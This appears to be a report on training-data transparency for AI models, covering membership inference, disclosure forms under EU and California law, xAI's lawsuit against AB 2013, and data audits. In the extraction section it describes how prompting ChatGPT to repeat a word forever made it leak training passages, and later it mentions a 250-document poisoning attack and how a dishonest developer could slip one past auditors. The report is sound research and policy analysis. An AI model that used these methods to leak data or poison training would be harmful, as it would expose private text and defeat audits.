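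One test of whether a model's predictions fit the physical world fails when a closed model hides its probabilities. In one example, a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something, and researchers check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". A closed model might answer "clothes", which doesn't show which of the two words it rated more probable. Anyone with the weights can compute both probabilities.

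According to the table, hidden weights and changing versions get in the way of more research than hidden data does. But the table overstates what researchers can do with open-weight models. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that an unknown overlap between training and test data can distort results, and researchers had Qwen's weights throughout the dispute over its scores. The "yes" for measuring and comparing models holds only if the test is newer than the models or someone can search their training data.

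Published software engineering research often lacks what others need to check it. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, 394 from an earlier literature review and 246 from recent editions of three leading conferences. They looked for seven kinds of problem, including missing code, unavailable data and unclear model versions. Practices had improved modestly, but gaps remained common. Conferences award badges to papers that share their materials, but they found that a badge often meant only that the materials existed, not that they would run.

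*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) cites a study of 85 conference papers from 2024. Eighteen of them used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of those papers had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

Closed training data explains very little of this. For 13 of the 18 papers, the obstacle was the researchers' own incomplete materials. The other five may have failed because OpenAI had changed its models or because outputs vary from run to run. There was also no comparison group of papers that used open models. Baltes and colleagues advise researchers to include an open model in every such study, which would give later teams at least one stable model to rerun.

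### What inspectors found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of 5.85 billion links to images with captions, and Stability AI and others used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared digital fingerprints of images from the dataset with databases of known child sexual abuse material. He reported 3,226 suspected entries that December, about one in 1.8 million, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. He expected the true number to be higher because many links no longer worked and the databases cover only known images.

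LAION took the dataset offline the same month. In August 2024, after working with child-protection groups, it published a new version with 2,236 links removed. Around the same time, the company Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Thiel had wanted taken out of circulation. Human Rights Watch also examined a tiny part of the dataset and found 170 photos of Brazilian children, some with names in the caption or link.

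Publishing LAION-5B also created a risk, because anyone who downloaded the images could have ended up with illegal ones. A developer or an outside auditor can run the same fingerprint check on a private dataset, but without an outside inspection, the public has only the developer's word that it has checked. LAION-5B is therefore a strong argument for letting outsiders inspect data, but a weaker one for releasing it to everyone.

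Some safety experiments require researchers to control the training data as well as see it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text about biological weapons. The models trained without this text resisted later training on it more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

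This comparison requires a model that never saw the text, so nobody could have run it with finished weights, but the team needed only public data. Outsiders can't test whether filtering would work as well in a frontier model, which has far more parameters and much more text from which it could piece the knowledge together. Anthropic has reported promising results from its own filtering experiment, but others cannot repeat it on the same data.

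### Recovering training data from the outside

*Membership inference* tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the model has seen it. Researchers often score these methods by AUC, the chance that a method can tell a text from the training data apart from one outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

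In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tested five methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. They used the Pythia models, whose training data is public, so they could check every result. In most settings the methods did barely better than guessing, even on a model with 12 billion parameters. Detection is hard because a large model is usually trained on each text only once or a few times, and because a new article may share many phrases with older ones. Some earlier studies that reported success had compared old training texts with newer texts from outside the corpus, so their methods may have been detecting the date. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues used a much stronger method, which requires training many comparison models, and the AUC still stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions, where 0.5 is guessing. A novelist could learn little from such a result about whether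 a company trained on her book.

*Extraction* gives firmer evidence, because the model reproduces the text itself. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and eventually it sometimes produced passages from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200, and confirmed them by finding the same text in a large collection of public web data. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. It had memorized far less of most other books.

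Extracting a text from a model can show that it was in the corpus, but failing to extract it is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the open model GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of its training data, so extraction might never reach much of the rest. Nasr's method of confirmation also works only for text that appears in public collections, which excludes the expert-written examples and graded tasks that developers guard most closely.

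### Proving what went into a model

Publishing a corpus doesn't prove that the developer trained on it and nothing else. Someone could repeat the training and compare the weights, but in practice the weights would differ slightly even if the developer had been honest. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Different processors add in different orders, and the differences build up over a long training run.

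*OPEN-1B* describes a model from the company Gensyn that avoids this problem. Gensyn's software performs every calculation in the same order on any supported machine, from a data-center processor to an Apple laptop. A single starting number fixes the order of the training text, however many processors share the work. Anyone can therefore replay one training step and check whether the result matches the published record bit for bit.

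The model is small, with 1.6 billion parameters, and was trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of the number used for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B. It scores 50.1 on a standard set of ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B before mid-training. Fixing the order of calculations also slows the hardware down, and nobody has shown that the method works for a frontier model.

Checking the whole run takes about as much computation as training did, which was nearly 28 days on 48 H100 processors, or close to four years on one. Gensyn's approach is to divide the 80,957 steps among many volunteers. If a dishonest developer had altered a single step, volunteers who replayed 10,000 steps chosen at random would have a 12% chance of catching it. Altering one step may be enough for an attack. The poisoning attack by Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, and a typical step of this run processed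 4.7 million tokens, enough for more than 3,000 documents of average length. To rule out such an attack, the volunteers would have to replay nearly every step.

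## Whether disclosure laws have opened the data

Gensyn published everything that went into its model, but most developers disclose only what they choose to. The European Union and California now require them to describe their training data publicly. The resulting documents confirm which broad kinds of data developers use, but those from leading companies are too general to show which sources they relied on or how much they took from each.

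### What companies disclosed voluntarily

The best measure of disclosure before these laws took effect is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. It has 100 indicators, and a company earns a point for each one on which it has published enough information. Twenty indicators concern training data (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Twelve of these cover how the developer acquired the data, three cover how it processed the data, and five cover properties such as size and mix of languages. To earn the point for licensed data, for example, a company has to name its five largest sources.

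The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the weakest areas, as it had been in both earlier editions. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their data, and IBM was the only company whose training data outsiders could rebuild. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results.

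The fall in the average exaggerates the change in behavior. The researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and made others stricter. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without these four, the average would have been

(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 = 49.2

so adding them accounts for about half of the fall.

Some companies did become more secretive. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's dropped from 55 to 18, but part of that may reflect less effort, since Mistral wrote its own report for the index in 2024 and the researchers had to collect the information themselves in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) says that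 Meta did submit a report that year, so its low score is harder to excuse.

The December 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, scored OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4. It came out before California's law took effect, so it cannot show whether the law changed anything.

### The EU's form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a form from the European Commission. Under the Act as adopted, this duty began on August 2, 2025, for new models. For models put on the market before that date, developers have until August 2027. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, order a developer to comply, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

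OpenAI seems to have paid attention to the enforcement date. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30. Both are marked version 1, although GPT-5.2 had been available since December 2025. Its summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated September 2, the day before OpenAI released the model in the EU.

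The table gives the main fields of the Astra form and OpenAI's answers.

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, for text |
| Licensing deals with rights holders | Neither "yes" nor "no", but "other" |
| Other private datasets | Yes, covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
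| Crawler | GPTBot |
| Most relevant domains crawled | Kinds of website, without names |
| User data | Conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, unless users opt out |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialized models |
| Other sources | Work by vendors and experienced professionals |

OpenAI chose the top range for every type of data, so a reader can learn very little from the sizes. Meta's Llama 3.1, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion, would fall into the same range as Astra. OpenAI also reports using public datasets of images, audio and video, but does not name any.

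The field for crawled domains could have been the most useful part of the form. The Commission instructs developers to name the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. From that list, a newspaper could see whether its website was a major source. OpenAI instead lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites", which could describe almost any large crawl.

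OpenAI's answer on licensing is similarly vague. It says its partnerships "may include" access to non-public archives but names no partner. News Corp and other publishers have announced their deals with OpenAI, so naming them would have revealed little.

OpenAI says its crawled data was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so its own crawler cannot have collected the earliest pages. They may come from Common Crawl or another archive, but OpenAI does not identify the source.

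Still, the form contains several facts that the Astra system card leaves out. OpenAI generates some synthetic data with other companies' models. It uses much of its audio and video as transcripts and captions. It consults a US government list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which websites to exclude. However, it describes the list only as a "signal", which is not a promise that the corpus contains no pirated works.

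### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, whatever the size of the developer. It exempts systems used only for security or only for flying aircraft, and military or national-security systems available only to federal agencies. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering at least 12 items, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces in full.

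OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in five short paragraphs. The table compares most of the required items with what the summary says.

| Required item | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems "better understand human language and the world" |
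| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Some data may be under copyright |
| Whether purchased or licensed | Some data comes through partnerships |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
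| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 by 2019, so the 2021 date presumably refers only to the systems that the law covers. The 2018 starting date is hard to reconcile with the 2013 date in the EU form. OpenAI may have begun gathering data in 2018, and 2013 may be when somebody first saved the oldest pages, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

A developer that had downloaded books from a pirate site could give much the same answers. Meta's LLaMA team, for example, counted the pirated Books3 collection as "publicly available" data.

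Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the law's list item by item, which makes it easier to check. Inflection discloses that its own datasets include material it commissioned and "synthetic distilled data", which means it trains on other models' output. But under "Sources and Owners" it names no owner except itself. To explain how the data serves the models' purpose, it cites its mission to "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)" without describing the data.

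Anthropic's first statement was also broad, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) believes many smaller developers were waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish, and will probably copy their approach. If California does not object, these first statements could set the standard for other developers.

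AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. The state would likely enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), which also reports that the California Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a short disclosure of its own the next day. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing AB 2013 against xAI during the case.

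xAI's first argument rests on property rights. The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court has applied this to trade secrets. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its cleaning methods in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It argues, for example, that every developer might collect legal text from the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious site such as Justia could gain an advantage, which it would lose once rivals knew.

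The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it got from other people. But under a 2006 ruling that xAI cites, a new combination of public information can be a trade secret even if each piece is available to anyone, which weakens the objection.

Judge Jesus Bernal rejected the property argument in March 2026 because xAI had described the industry in general and not its own data. According to PPC Land (2026), he noted that the company never alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. xAI also acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, so xAI can try again with specific evidence.

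The free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. xAI objects that California is forcing it to speak, and wants the court to apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and be closely tailored to it. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. That calls for *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but an injunction requires more.

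xAI also called the law too vague, partly because it does not define "dataset". Bernal observed that xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by November 28 and that Bernal had paused the rest of the case. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

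On appeal, xAI argues that "consumer curiosity" is not a good enough reason to compel speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replies that buyers can use the summaries to compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports the state in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It wants courts to apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about products.

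Both sides' arguments assume more detailed disclosures than companies have made so far under AB 2013. xAI warns that the law will give rivals a "roadmap", but it said its own disclosure gives away no trade secrets, and OpenAI's five paragraphs would not help a rival much either. California has a hard time arguing that customers can compare products using statements this vague. The underlying dispute is over how much more detail the state could demand later. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where that power would end.

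Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the ruling could undermine AI disclosure requirements across the United States beyond those for training data, even if xAI does not win.

### Pressure from Washington

The federal government is also trying to limit state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which is xAI's main complaint about AB 2013.

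An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do it. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI in a different case, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota's law restricts what a product can do, so a ruling on it may have little bearing on disclosure laws. But the department's support shows that the administration is willing to join the company's lawsuits against states.

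### What lawsuits have revealed

*Discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other, has produced much more specific information than either law. The authors' suit against Anthropic revealed which pirate libraries the company used, roughly how many books it took from each, and when, while OpenAI's two summaries contain no comparable detail.

The public sees only a small part of what the lawyers see, however, because courts usually issue protective orders that forbid the other side to share confidential material. A judge can issue such an order without deciding that every fact in the documents is a trade secret. xAI therefore overstates what a September 2024 order in a suit by authors against OpenAI means when it cites the order as evidence that judges already treat training data as a trade secret. Even so, most details become public only if a judge puts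 them in a ruling or refuses to seal them.

Discovery also requires someone with a legal claim and enough money to pursue it. Newspapers can afford to have experts search OpenAI's data for months, but an individual illustrator usually cannot. A researcher who suspects contamination has no legal claim. Lawyers who get access to the data search for their clients' works, so they have no reason to look for test questions or dangerous material.

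### What different readers would need

Copyright owners, scientists and safety auditors all find the current summaries too general, but more detail of the same kind would not satisfy all three.

| Reader | Main question | What a rule would have to require |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright owner | Did you use my work, and how did you get it? | An answer about each work, on request |
| Scientist | Did the model see the test, and what else did it learn from? | Published overlap counts and shares of the mix |
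| Safety auditor | Does the data contain anything dangerous or illegal? | Confidential access to the data itself |

Copyright owners need to know whether their individual works were used in training. California lawmakers have considered a bill for this purpose, AB 412. The 2025 version would have let owners sue a developer that failed to give them the required list or notice, for the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 412*, 2025). Mark Gray, an OpenAI representative, urged lawmakers not to require such disclosure (Wu, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, 2025). He pointed to the company's growing number of partnerships with copyright holders, but these help only the owners who have one.

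Opponents also think developers could not comply. Joe Mullin argues in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that the information the bill requires often does not exist. His argument is strong if a developer has to identify every copyrighted work in its corpus, because most web pages lack reliable ownership records. The task is much easier if the owner supplies the work and the developer only has to search for it. A developer can find a novel by matching long runs of words, though altered images need a different kind of search. The developer would also have to disclose where its copy came from, which mattered in Anthropic's case.

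Scientists care less about who owns a text than about how it affects a model's results. Neither the EU form nor the 12-item list in California's AB 2013 has an item for overlap with benchmarks, known as contamination. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers raised contamination in a brief supporting AB 2013. A better rule would require developers to search their data for every benchmark whose score they publish, and to report the number of matches and the score on the questions without matches. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-3 in 2020, so the work is clearly feasible, and rivals would learn almost nothing from the results about how to build a better corpus.

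Scientists who want to know why a model has a particular skill would also need the shares of the main types of data at each stage of training. To test possible causes, they would still need fully open models.

Safety auditors need to see the data because the worst material is what a developer has failed to notice. OpenAI's EU form lists precautions against illegal content that "may include" keyword rules and matching against known files, but it omits the number of items found and any error rate. An auditor with access could run the same kind of check that found abuse images in LAION-5B, look for signs of data poisoning, and test whether the filters for dangerous knowledge worked.

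Such an audit is only useful if the developer shows the auditor the data it actually used. As a safeguard, the developer could give the auditor a fingerprint of every data file before training starts, which would take much less computation than replaying the training run. The auditor would then notice if the developer swapped or edited those files later, although the developer could still leave a file off the list.
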